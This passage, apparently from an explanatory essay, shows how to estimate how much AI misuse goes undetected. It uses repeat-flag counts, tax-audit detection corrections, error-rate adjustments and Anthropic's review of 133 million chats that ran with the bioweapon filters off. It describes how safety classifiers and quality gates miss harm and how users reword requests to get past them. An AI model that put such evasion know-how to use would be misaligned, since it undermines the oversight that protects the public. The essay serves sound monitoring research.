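|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Bans prevent half of second flags | 945 | 45 | 9,900 | 4,500 |
| 341 innocent accounts get one false flag each | 1,241 | 90 | 8,600 | 4,500 |
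| Half the people with two flags used a separate account for each | 990 | 45 | 10,900 | 4,500 |
| Closer watching gives 90 of the singles a second flag | 810 | 180 | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 more accounts evade the classifier completely | 900 | 90 | 4,500 | 14,500 |

False flags mostly add users who were flagged only once. The formula squares the number of these users, so false flags tend to raise the estimate, and reviewers have to remove them first, as they did for the bell curve. An innocent user whom the classifier flags every week, such as a chemistry teacher, would instead add to the number of users flagged repeatedly and lower the estimate.

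The row on separate accounts matters if the aim is to count people. False names and typing errors caused the same problem in the Dutch records, where the authorities found about 49,000 possible duplicate registrations before fingerprints and facial images became standard in 2014. Van der Heijden and colleagues say their earlier estimates were too high to the extent that they included duplicates that better identification has since removed. AI companies can link accounts by payment details or devices, but a careful offender will avoid leaving such links.

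If detections aren't independent, the estimate can be too low or too high. If the police keep picking up people they already know, or a company watches an account more closely after its first flag, repeats become too common and the estimate too low. The same happens when a user sends one blocked request five times in a minute and the log counts five flags. Counting at most one flag per account per day would help. Repeats can also become too rare, which makes the estimate too high. Users learn from a refusal that the classifier noticed them, so some give up and others find a wording that works. Both groups may be flagged only once, as are users banned after their first flag.

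The extra accounts in the last row do not appear in the log, like the evasive requests that the bell curve missed. *singleRcapture* (2024), a software package for these models, warns that the estimate covers only units with some chance of being observed. The Dutch police caught 51 Filipinos in five years, while journalists have put the number of undocumented Filipino domestic workers at 8,000 to 30,000. Van der Heijden and colleagues consider the journalists' figures unsupported, but they agree that people who work in private homes have little chance of being caught. Repeat arrests therefore can't be used to estimate how many there are.

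### When the bound still holds

Evasive accounts, closer watching and differences between accounts make the formula's estimate too low, so it remains a valid minimum. Bans, false flags, duplicate accounts and users who change their behaviour can make it too high. The minimum is usable if the company has reviewed the flags, linked accounts as well as it can, and left the flagged accounts alone during the period it counts. The log should also contain enough repeat flags that a few accounts can't change the estimate much. The four repeat arrests of Surinamese and Turkish people in the Dutch data were too few for that.

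The cleanest data would come from a classifier that runs silently, without refusals or bans. Anthropic's background run of its weapons classifier was a test of this kind, although the company's existing safeguards were presumably still acting on some of the same accounts. Leaving dangerous accounts open just to count their second flags would be hard to defend, but a test of a new classifier produces those counts anyway, as long as someone records which account each flag came from.

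## Tax audits: estimating the violations that examiners miss

The Dutch estimates depended on the police catching some people more than once. Tax agencies can instead compare examiners, some of whom find much more than others. If two examiners check similar tax returns and one finds twice as much unreported income, the other is presumably missing at least half of what is there. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses this reasoning to correct its estimate of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time.

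The newest official estimate of the tax gap is $696 billion, for tax year 2022. The IRS attributes $539 billion of it to understated returns and the rest to people who didn't file on time or didn't pay what they had reported. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, explains that the agency projected the figure partly from audits of 2014–2016 returns and expects to collect about $90 billion of it eventually. An update due in autumn 2025 still hadn't appeared in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

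### One equation for the taxpayer and one for the examiner

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the correction, which he called *detection-controlled estimation*. His early version, in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), assumed that an examiner found either all the evasion on a return or none of it. His *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991) allowed for the examiner finding any fraction.

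The first equation is a Tobit model, like the one for hours of work, with hidden income in place of hours. The taxpayer's inclination to evade depends on things like income and owning a business, plus noise. The second equation gives the fraction of the hidden income that the examiner finds, which depends on who the examiner is and how complex the return is, plus noise. A value above 1 means the examiner finds everything, and a value below 0 means nothing is found.

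Write *m* for the inclination that the taxpayer's characteristics predict, *q* for the predicted fraction found, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the spread of the noise in each equation. An audit can come up empty because there was nothing to find or because the examiner missed it. Together these have probability

$$P(\text{nothing found}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_1}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

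where the product is the probability that the taxpayer evaded and the examiner found at least some of it.

If the examiner finds an amount *a*, either that was everything, or the taxpayer hid some larger amount *y* and the examiner found the fraction *a*/*y*. The likelihood adds up these possibilities:

$$f(a)=\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\varphi\!\left(\frac{a-m}{\sigma_1}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-1}{\sigma_2}\right)+\int_a^\infty \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-m}{\sigma_1}\right)\frac{1}{\sigma_2\,y}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a/y-q}{\sigma_2}\right)dy$$

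The analyst multiplies the terms for all the returns to get the likelihood of the sample, then finds the parameters that maximize it. The model assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none.

### What differences between examiners can show

Feinstein used 2,267 audited returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of these returns, and he estimated a separate detection rate for each of those examiners. The average rate was about 50%, so he estimated total evasion by multiplying what examiners had found by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4.

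Comparing examiners is informative because the IRS, rather than the taxpayer, decides who audits whom. If one examiner finds $1,000 per return on average and another finds $500 on similar returns, the second detects half as much evasion as the first. But this gives only the ratio of their detection rates, which could be 100% and 50%, or 50% and 25%. Total evasion would be twice as high in the second case.

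Feinstein shows that in one simple version of the model, the data determine only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate. If examiners find evasion on 30% of returns, 60% of taxpayers might evade, with examiners catching half of them, or 40% might evade, with examiners catching three quarters. Other versions produce separate estimates, but those estimates depend on the assumed shapes of the curves, as the fit to Galton's horses did. Feinstein describes the method as finding the "best" examiners in the data and measuring everyone else against them. The estimated detection rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model.

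Other results also cast doubt on the estimates. The model put detection slightly lower for overstated deductions than for unreported income, although tax experts generally think deductions are easier to catch because they leave a paper trail. When Feinstein assumed instead that examiners caught all overstated deductions, the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77. When he let detection be better on returns with more evasion, the examiners' rates moved closer together, so some of the apparent differences in skill probably came from differences in the returns they examined.

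The method put the total tax gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion from the IRS's older method. The older method relied mainly on a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked returns using records they didn't normally have. Feinstein reasonably took the agreement as support for both figures, but that support is weaker than it looks because neither method could count income that left no record and that even the best examiners missed.

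### How much the correction adds

The IRS starts by auditing a probability sample of tax returns, which covered 105,167 taxpayers for tax years 2006–2013. High earners were more likely to be selected, so the IRS weights the results to correct for this. The random sample lets the IRS estimate violations on returns nobody examined, and Feinstein's method estimates the violations that examiners missed on the returns they did examine. A log of flagged requests does not include a random sample of all requests.

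The two main assumptions in the current version of the correction are that the IRS assigns examiners to returns more or less at random and that some examiners find every violation. The IRS then estimates what the audits would have found if every examiner had been that good.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its *Tax Gap* (2024), the correction raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the final figure is evasion that no examiner found. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why examiners missed so much. The IRS agreed to do this analysis, and in 2025 it said it planned to use a new method in its summer 2026 publication.

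Outsiders cannot easily judge how uncertain the totals are, because the IRS (2023) reports no standard errors. It omits them because it combines several methods and then projects the results into later years. The tax gap also includes honest mistakes, not only fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, a wide range even for an agency with audit data.

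### Offshore accounts and private businesses

The assumption that the best examiners find everything is badly wrong for some of the richest taxpayers. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* by comparing random audits with several other sources of IRS data. Random audits found that people had failed to report 4.0% of all income, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01% of the income distribution. The lower figure could mean that the very rich are unusually honest or that the audits missed some of their unreported income.

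The IRS also runs ordinary audits, which mostly target returns it expects to be wrong. Between 2007 and 2013, these covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and found $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits produced an estimate below 0.05% for the whole group. Chance might explain the gap between that estimate and the 1.2% minimum, but Guyton and colleagues say it can't if the targeted audits found only half of the group's evasion.

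Offshore accounts provided a more direct test. From 2008 the US government made foreign banks hand over records and let people who came forward avoid prosecution. This gave the researchers lists of taxpayers who had probably been hiding money abroad, some of whom had earlier been randomly audited. Examiners had flagged fewer than five people in one group of 41 whose audits included a check for foreign accounts, and fewer than five in another group of 98.

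This test is somewhat unfair to the examiners, because anyone they had caught earlier would have had no hidden account left to disclose and so wouldn't be on the lists. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole population. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the lists, far more than one would estimate from the random audits, even though the lists include only people who came forward.

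The other large gap was in *pass-through businesses*, whose profits count as their owners' personal income. When examiners audited an owner, they opened the business's own tax return in fewer than 5% of cases. They found 4.6% of this income unreported. Separate random audits of 4,515 businesses of one such type found 19.5% unreported.

Guyton and colleagues then used cautious, moderate and aggressive assumptions to estimate how much income the random audits had missed. The last row of the table adds their moderate version of the IRS's correction.

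| | Random audits alone | Cautious | Middle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Share of the top 1%'s income that is unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| The same, with the IRS's correction | 12.4% | 14.1% | 17.1% | 21.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. Hidden offshore income, for instance, ranges from $29 billion under the cautious assumptions to $165 billion under the aggressive ones. But all three versions greatly increase the top 1%'s share, while total unreported income rises by only 11% to 29% before the IRS's correction. An estimate can therefore be nearly right about the total but badly wrong about who is responsible.

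The IRS's correction can't fill this gap because it adds only the evasion that the best examiners would have found, which Guyton and colleagues call "detectable but undetected." The best examiners also missed offshore accounts, and most of them didn't examine the books of complex businesses.

### The argument over who hid the income

The correction was designed to produce a total, so researchers need further assumptions to work out who hid the money. In the first version of *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated that the top 1% failed to report over 20% of its income. They got this figure by multiplying the unreported income that examiners had found by factors between about 2 and 4, depending on the type of income and the broad group each taxpayer belonged to.

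The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected that multiplying detected evasion by three or four had an "inherent upward bias". A taxpayer with a very large amount of detected evasion probably had a thorough examiner, who left little to find. Multiplying that amount adds nonexistent income to someone who already looks rich. They proposed factors that fall from 8 for the smallest detected amounts to 1 for the largest.

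Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, answered with an example. Suppose 10% of examiners find all the evasion in a return and 90% find a fifth of it. On average they find 28%, so the multiplier is about 3.6. Now take ten taxpayers who each hid $100,000, one of whom gets the thorough examiner. That taxpayer's estimate becomes $357,000, and the other nine get about $71,000 each. The total is still $1 million. Auten and Splinter object to the one estimate that is too high, and Reck and colleagues point out that the nine that are too low matter too.

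Which error is larger at the top depends on which factors are used and how they are applied. When Reck and colleagues applied Auten and Splinter's factors to total income, evasion by the top 1% fell, as the critics had said. When they applied falling factors of their own to each type of income separately, it stayed about the same or rose. They concluded that the direction of the bias was unclear. That seems right, but they were also conceding that the original estimate was less reliable than one would like. The 2025 version of the paper replaces those multipliers with simpler assumptions about each group's share. Even so, varying these assumptions changes the estimated evasion rate of the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points.

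Auten and Splinter also thought 15% was a better guess than 20% for unreported pass-through business income. They didn't dispute that random audits miss a good deal of offshore and pass-through evasion. Their own work on inequality put the top 1%'s share of unreported income at about 18%, while Guyton and colleagues' range, with the IRS's correction, is 21.9% to 39.4%. In Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter defended an earlier version of their approach by saying it agrees with special audit studies. That agreement is weaker evidence because the main complaint is that audits overlook the same things.

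### Two classifiers on the same traffic

An AI company could compare classifiers the way Feinstein compared examiners. Suppose it sends each request at random to one of two classifiers, and reviewers check all the flags. The first finds 159 harmful requests per million, as in the invented log, and a stricter one finds 360. Both received the same mix of traffic, so the first must be missing at least 201 per million. If the company assumed the stricter classifier was perfect, as the IRS does with its best examiners, it would estimate the total at 360 per million, when the true total is 1,000.

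The reviewers are essential because a stricter classifier may just flag more harmless requests. Reck and colleagues have the same worry about tax audits, where the most thorough examiners might be demanding more than the law requires. The official estimates use the examiners' figures from before any appeal.

If both classifiers score every request, the company also learns how many harmful requests both found. It can then use the overlap method that the Dutch researchers tried with two lists, and estimate the total by dividing 159 × 360 by the number both found. In each row below, the true total is 1,000.

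| How the classifiers relate | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 57 | 1,000 |
| Neither can recognise 400 of the requests, and their misses are independent on the rest | 95 | 600 |
| The stricter one finds everything the other finds | 159 | 360 |

The last row shows the result when the "second classifier" is the first one with a lower threshold. The company learns only about the extra requests it now catches. Two separately built classifiers should do better, but if they were trained on similar examples, they will probably miss many of the same requests, and the estimate will again be too low. In the middle row, the method correctly counts the 600 requests that at least one classifier had some chance of finding. Adding a third classifier wouldn't reveal the other 400 unless it could detect something the first two can't.

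The second classifier also has to score traffic that the first one doesn't flag. In Anthropic's two-stage system for weapons requests, the classifier that uses more compute normally scores only what the lightweight probe forwards, so comparing their results can't show what the probe misses.

The IRS found the offshore accounts by getting new information, such as bank records obtained through court orders, not by hiring stricter examiners. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents might be reports from victims or evidence from a police investigation, which can lead the company to requests that every classifier scored as harmless.

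People whom all the detectors miss also differ from those they catch. Guyton and colleagues explain this with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. A shell company isn't worth setting up to hide $5,000, but its cost is small relative to $5 million. More audits make it more attractive if auditors can't see through it. Consistent with this model, the top 0.01% held 21% of the offshore wealth that one group of taxpayers disclosed, compared with about 7% of wealth that isn't hidden.

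Misuse of AI plausibly works the same way. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent might spend a week finding a wording that gets past the classifier, while someone who is just curious won't. Serious attempts would then make up a larger share of the missed requests than of the flagged ones. A company that multiplied the number of flags in every category by the same factor would underestimate the most dangerous categories, even if its total was right.

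## A quality gate that caught one failure in five: correcting counts with known error rates

Comparing two classifiers shows only how much one misses relative to the other. A company that knows how often its classifier misses misuse and how often it flags harmless use can correct the flag count with one line of arithmetic. Epidemiologists have had this correction for medical tests since 1978. In June 2026, researchers tried it on the results of an automatic check of an AI agent that takes coffee orders, and found that the check missed too many failures for the correction to work.

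### The coffee-ordering agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. It searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. In the test conversations, a program played a customer of a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judge then marked each conversation pass or fail on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate quality gate gave the overall pass or fail.

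An analyst read the full transcripts to find what these checks missed, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch the analyst found nine patterns, and the automatic checks had caught two of them, a sensitivity of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Pooled over all batches, sensitivity was about 18%. The gate passed every conversation in a batch of 100, but the human review confirmed 23 defects.

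Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching the two patterns, but the second result seems to contradict this. Their numbering suggests that the 100 conversations include the earlier batch, and the gate failed none of the 100, so it can't have caught anything in that batch. The two catches probably came from the judge's marks, which the system also logs. If so, the one-in-five rate is the judge's, and the gate's own sensitivity was about zero.

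In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faulty order confirmations or carts. The judge had no category for such faults, so it marked 113 of the 114 down for brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations because its code never reads the judge's marks. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't answer or breaks a hard-coded rule.

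Human reviewers miss defects too. Two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 found by both. The overlap method from the previous section gives an estimated total of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. The 23 confirmed defects come from one analyst's reading, so they are probably an undercount.

### From flag rate to prevalence

Write *r* for the flag rate, the share of all requests that the classifier flags. As before, *p* is prevalence, *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate. Flags on harmful requests make up *sp* of all requests, and flags on harmless ones make up *f*(1 − *p*), so

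$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Moving *f* to the left gives *r* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), and therefore

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear if nothing were harmful, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for misses. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and computer scientists often call it *adjusted count*. It fails if *s* equals *f*, because the classifier then flags harmful and harmless requests equally often.

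Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from East Africa, where a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and 1 of 32 without it, so *s* is 94.1% and *f* is 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. One more false positive in that study would have raised *f* to 6.3%, above the 5.3% who tested positive, and made the estimated prevalence negative.

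Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to ask what a gate's report might mean. Suppose a gate fails 10% of conversations.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity 18% | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 1% | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 5% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

The true share of defective conversations would be between 29% and 56%, or three to six times what the gate reported. Zhang and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude illustration, which is about right because they assumed the false-positive rates. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimate would be zero.

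The sensitivities also apply to patterns, while the formula needs the sensitivity for single conversations. If a pattern appeared in ten conversations and the checks had a 2.5% chance of catching each conversation, they would catch at least one 22% of the time. But the test program favoured complicated orders, which are the hardest to check, so sensitivity on ordinary orders would probably be higher.

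### A gate that flags nothing

For the batch of 100 conversations, *r* is zero, so the formula gives −*f*/(*s* − *f*). That is at most zero, even though reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the count can't be corrected when the gate flags nothing, because there is no signal to scale up.

A count of zero flags can be informative if the gate catches some defects. If the company knew that its gate caught 20% of defective conversations, 100 conversations without a flag would be good evidence that fewer than about 15% were defective, because with more defects than that, at least one flag would have appeared more than 95% of the time. But this gate couldn't respond to the defects at all, so for them *s* and *f* were both zero. The formula becomes 0/0, and every prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well. People had to read transcripts to discover this,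 because nobody could have learned it from the gate's reports.

A gate can also flag many conversations and be just as uninformative. In an earlier run, the same gate failed 121 of 381 conversations, or 32%, every time because the agent hadn't answered. Putting that rate into the formula with a sensitivity of 20% and no false positives gives a prevalence of 159%. An impossible result like this at least shows that the error rates don't apply to those flags. Some researchers replace impossible values with the nearest possible one, which can hide the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, sets negative estimates to zero.

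### Correcting the invented log

In the invented log, the flag rate is 0.05%, the sensitivity is 15.9% and the false-positive rate is 0.034%. With the exact rates, the formula gives the true prevalence of 0.1%, but small errors in the rates change the result a lot.

| False-positive rate used | Sensitivity used | Estimated prevalence | Harmful requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034% (correct) | 15.9% (correct) | 0.10% | 1,000 |
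| 0.030% | 15.9% | 0.13% | 1,260 |
| 0.040% | 15.9% | 0.06% | 630 |
| 0.050% | 15.9% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.034% | 30% | 0.05% | 530 |

An error in sensitivity changes the estimate roughly in inverse proportion, so doubling the sensitivity roughly halves the estimate. The same percentage error in the false-positive rate, *f*, changes the estimate more because about two thirds of the flags are false. A 10% error in *f* adds or removes 34 flags, which is 21% of the 159 left after subtracting the false positives.

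Rogan and Gladen's variance formula shows how many labelled examples this takes. With *n* requests in the log, *m* labelled harmful examples and *k* labelled harmless ones,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{s(1-s)\,p^2}{m} + \frac{f(1-f)(1-p)^2}{k}\right]$$

When *p* is tiny, the factor *p*² makes the middle term nearly zero, while the last term stays almost the same size. With 1,000 labelled examples of each kind, uncertainty about *f* adds about 2,500 times as much variance as uncertainty about *s*.

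The relative standard error of a small rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of events. Estimating *f* to within 10% therefore takes about 100 false positives, which at a rate of 0.034% requires roughly 290,000 labelled harmless requests. Even with that many labels and sensitivity known exactly, the remaining uncertainty about *f* and chance variation in the number of flags give the estimated prevalence a relative standard error of about 26%, for a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.15%. Estimating sensitivity to within 10% takes only about 530 labelled harmful requests.

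Common problems need far fewer labels. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, took its error rates from 200 labelled add-ons, 63 of them vulnerable and 137 not. The correction moved the estimated share with flaws from 26.1% to 26.5%, with an uncertainty of about 5 points either way because there were so few labels. For the invented log, 137 harmless examples would be too few. The classifier would almost certainly flag none of them, so the analyst would set *f* to zero and estimate the prevalence at 0.31%, three times the true value.

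*Bootstrapping* is another way to measure the uncertainty. The analyst redraws the data at random many times, with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation each time. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used this method to evaluate how often language models express authoritarian attitudes. It redrew the models' answers and the human-labelled examples together, so its intervals include the uncertainty about the AI judges' error rates. For open-ended answers to survey questions, the corrected rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 52%, with an interval from 34% to 100%. An interval that wide is awkward to publish, but one that left out the uncertainty about the judges would have been misleading.

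A company that reviews its flags can estimate the rate of misuse without knowing the classifier's false-positive rate. The 159 confirmed harmful requests are 0.0159% of traffic, and dividing by a sensitivity of 15.9% gives an estimated rate of 0.1%. The full correction is needed mainly where nobody checks the flags, for instance when customers' privacy terms bar the company's staff from reading the text. Both methods require the company to know the sensitivity.

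### Measuring sensitivity

The most trustworthy way to measure sensitivity is to label a random sample of real traffic and count how many of the harmful requests the classifier flagged. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 530 harmful requests this way takes about 530,000 labels. A company with that many labels could estimate prevalence directly from the sample and wouldn't need the correction.

A cheaper method is to plant test cases. Staff write harmful requests, send them through the live system and count how many it flags. The company can also use *red-team prompts*, which people or other models write to get past the safeguards. Both sources quickly supply hundreds of harmful examples, but neither is a sample of what real offenders send.

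This matters because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of request. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers against the written policies of several platforms. For Instagram, the average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Suppose the invented classifier catches 40% of crudely worded harmful requests and 5% of carefully worded ones. If 31% of real misuse is crudely worded, its sensitivity is 15.9%. But if 71% of the test prompts are crudely worded, the measured sensitivity is 30%, and the company reports 530 harmful requests per million when the true number is 1,000.

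The error can also go the other way. Red-team prompts that the company kept because they got past an earlier classifier are harder to catch than ordinary misuse, so they make sensitivity look too low and prevalence too high. If the company has since trained the classifier on those prompts, it may now catch them more easily than ordinary misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that results on adversarial prompts don't represent real traffic, though it is describing tests of the model, not of a classifier.

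Doctors call this problem *spectrum bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who already had symptoms. Testing a safety classifier only on the 159 confirmed harmful flags would be an extreme case. Its measured sensitivity would be 100%, because it had flagged all of them.

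Even accurately measured error rates go out of date. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, point out that a classifier used for moderation can change the behaviour it measures, which makes its errors systematic. For example, blocked users may switch to wordings that score low. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, advise remeasuring error rates after any change to the product, traffic, guidelines or model.

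### What has to stay the same

Between measurements, a company has to assume that something about the classifier stays constant. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, set out a framework that makes the choice explicit. The analyst first *calibrates* the classifier by labelling a sample and working out what share of requests at each score are harmful. The analyst then *extrapolates* to later traffic without new labels, under one of two assumptions:

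- A score keeps its meaning. If 32% of flagged requests were harmful last month, 32% are harmful this month.
- Harmful and harmless requests each keep their distribution of scores, and only their proportions change. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate then stay constant, which is what the Rogan–Gladen correction needs.

These can give very different answers. In the invented log, 31.8% of flagged requests and 0.084% of unflagged ones are harmful. Here are three changes that might happen the following month, again with a million requests.

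| What changes | Flags | True number harmful | Estimate if scores keep their meaning | Estimate if distributions stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many harmful requests, of the same kinds | 659 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many high-scoring requests, with the same share harmful | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,160 | 4,150 |
| 1,000 extra harmful requests that all score low | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

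If misuse doubles, each flag is more likely to be correct. An analyst who assumes that a given score always indicates the same probability of misuse would treat 68% of the extra flags as false and report a rise of 5% instead of 100%. After news of a chemical attack, many more people might ask about nerve agents, with the same share of them intending harm. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which assumes a fixed false-positive rate, would then attribute all the extra flags to misuse and overestimate it more than threefold. Neither assumption accounts for requests worded to score low.

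Wu and Resnick suggest asking which way causation runs. A disease causes its symptoms, so a test's sensitivity may well stay the same as the disease spreads. A comment's words cause readers to judge it toxic, which makes it more plausible that the share of toxic comments at a given score stays the same. Misuse fits either description, depending on whether "harmful" means that the sender intended harm or that the text breaks a written policy. Even under a fixed policy, the share of violations at a given score can change. If two kinds of request both score 0.8 but one breaks the policy more often, the share at 0.8 depends on how common each kind is.

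They tested both assumptions on simulated data. Each simulation had 20,000 calibration items, of which they labelled up to 2,000, and 20,000 new items with a different mix.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence in new data | Estimate if scores keep their meaning | Estimate if distributions stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
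| Distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Meaning of scores | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Meaning of scores | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates when the assumption was right, but when it was wrong, the strong classifier's estimates were off by 3 to 7 percentage points and the weak one's by 36 to 65. The confidence intervals did not reflect these errors. The interval around the 23.9% estimate, for example, ran only from 22.6% to 25.7%. A safety classifier that catches 16% of misuse would be at the weak end, so the choice of assumption could easily matter more than everything else in the calculation.

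Wu and Resnick then estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube during 2022. They used Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and calibrated it on about 3,500 labelled comments from August 2021. By the end of 2022, the two assumptions led to opposite conclusions about whether Twitter or Reddit was more toxic.

In May 2022, Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments with the new version and recalibrated. The estimates that assumed constant distributions still fell sharply, while those that assumed scores keep their meaning barely moved. Toxicity presumably hadn't dropped so suddenly, so Wu and Resnick took this as a reason to prefer the second set. This is weak evidence, because such estimates also tend to move too little when prevalence really changes.

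The same issue arises with AI judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the new data, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can differ a lot. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Similarly, a company that applied last year's error rates to this year's traffic could report that misuse had fallen when it had actually risen.

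Wu and Resnick recommend labelling a second sample from the later data to see which assumption held. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that collected about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy and used recent labels to recalibrate its scores. For some policies, only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 broke the rules, and on many days the labelled items included no violations, even though the system used scores to choose which items to label. For those policies, Facebook reported an upper limit on prevalence instead of a best estimate.

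## Anthropic's search of 133 million unscreened exchanges

When Facebook's reviewers found no violations in a sample, the company reported an upper limit on prevalence. Anthropic faced a larger version of the same problem in 2026, with traffic that had no flags to correct. It disclosed the case in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose. The report came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July.

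### Eleven months without flags

To improve Claude, Anthropic pays outside firms to supply contractors who talk to the model and rate its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. The outside firms had vetted them, but many of those firms had no screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant.

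The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anyone counting flags from these platforms would have got zero for eleven months however the contractors behaved, so that zero, like the one from the coffee agent's quality gate, carried no information.

### The 1,197 marked transcripts

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its general-purpose models, to mark harmful biological content in every message the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, many of them from red-teaming exercises.

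| Source of the marked transcripts | Number | Number staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those 92 transcripts. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could be used for ordinary research or for a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

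This search is much better evidence than a log of flags, because it didn't begin with requests that an earlier classifier had picked out. But Sonnet 5 was also acting as a classifier, and staff read only what it had marked. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, mentions anyone reading a random sample of the unmarked transcripts. The 30 random transcripts were drawn from the marked ones.

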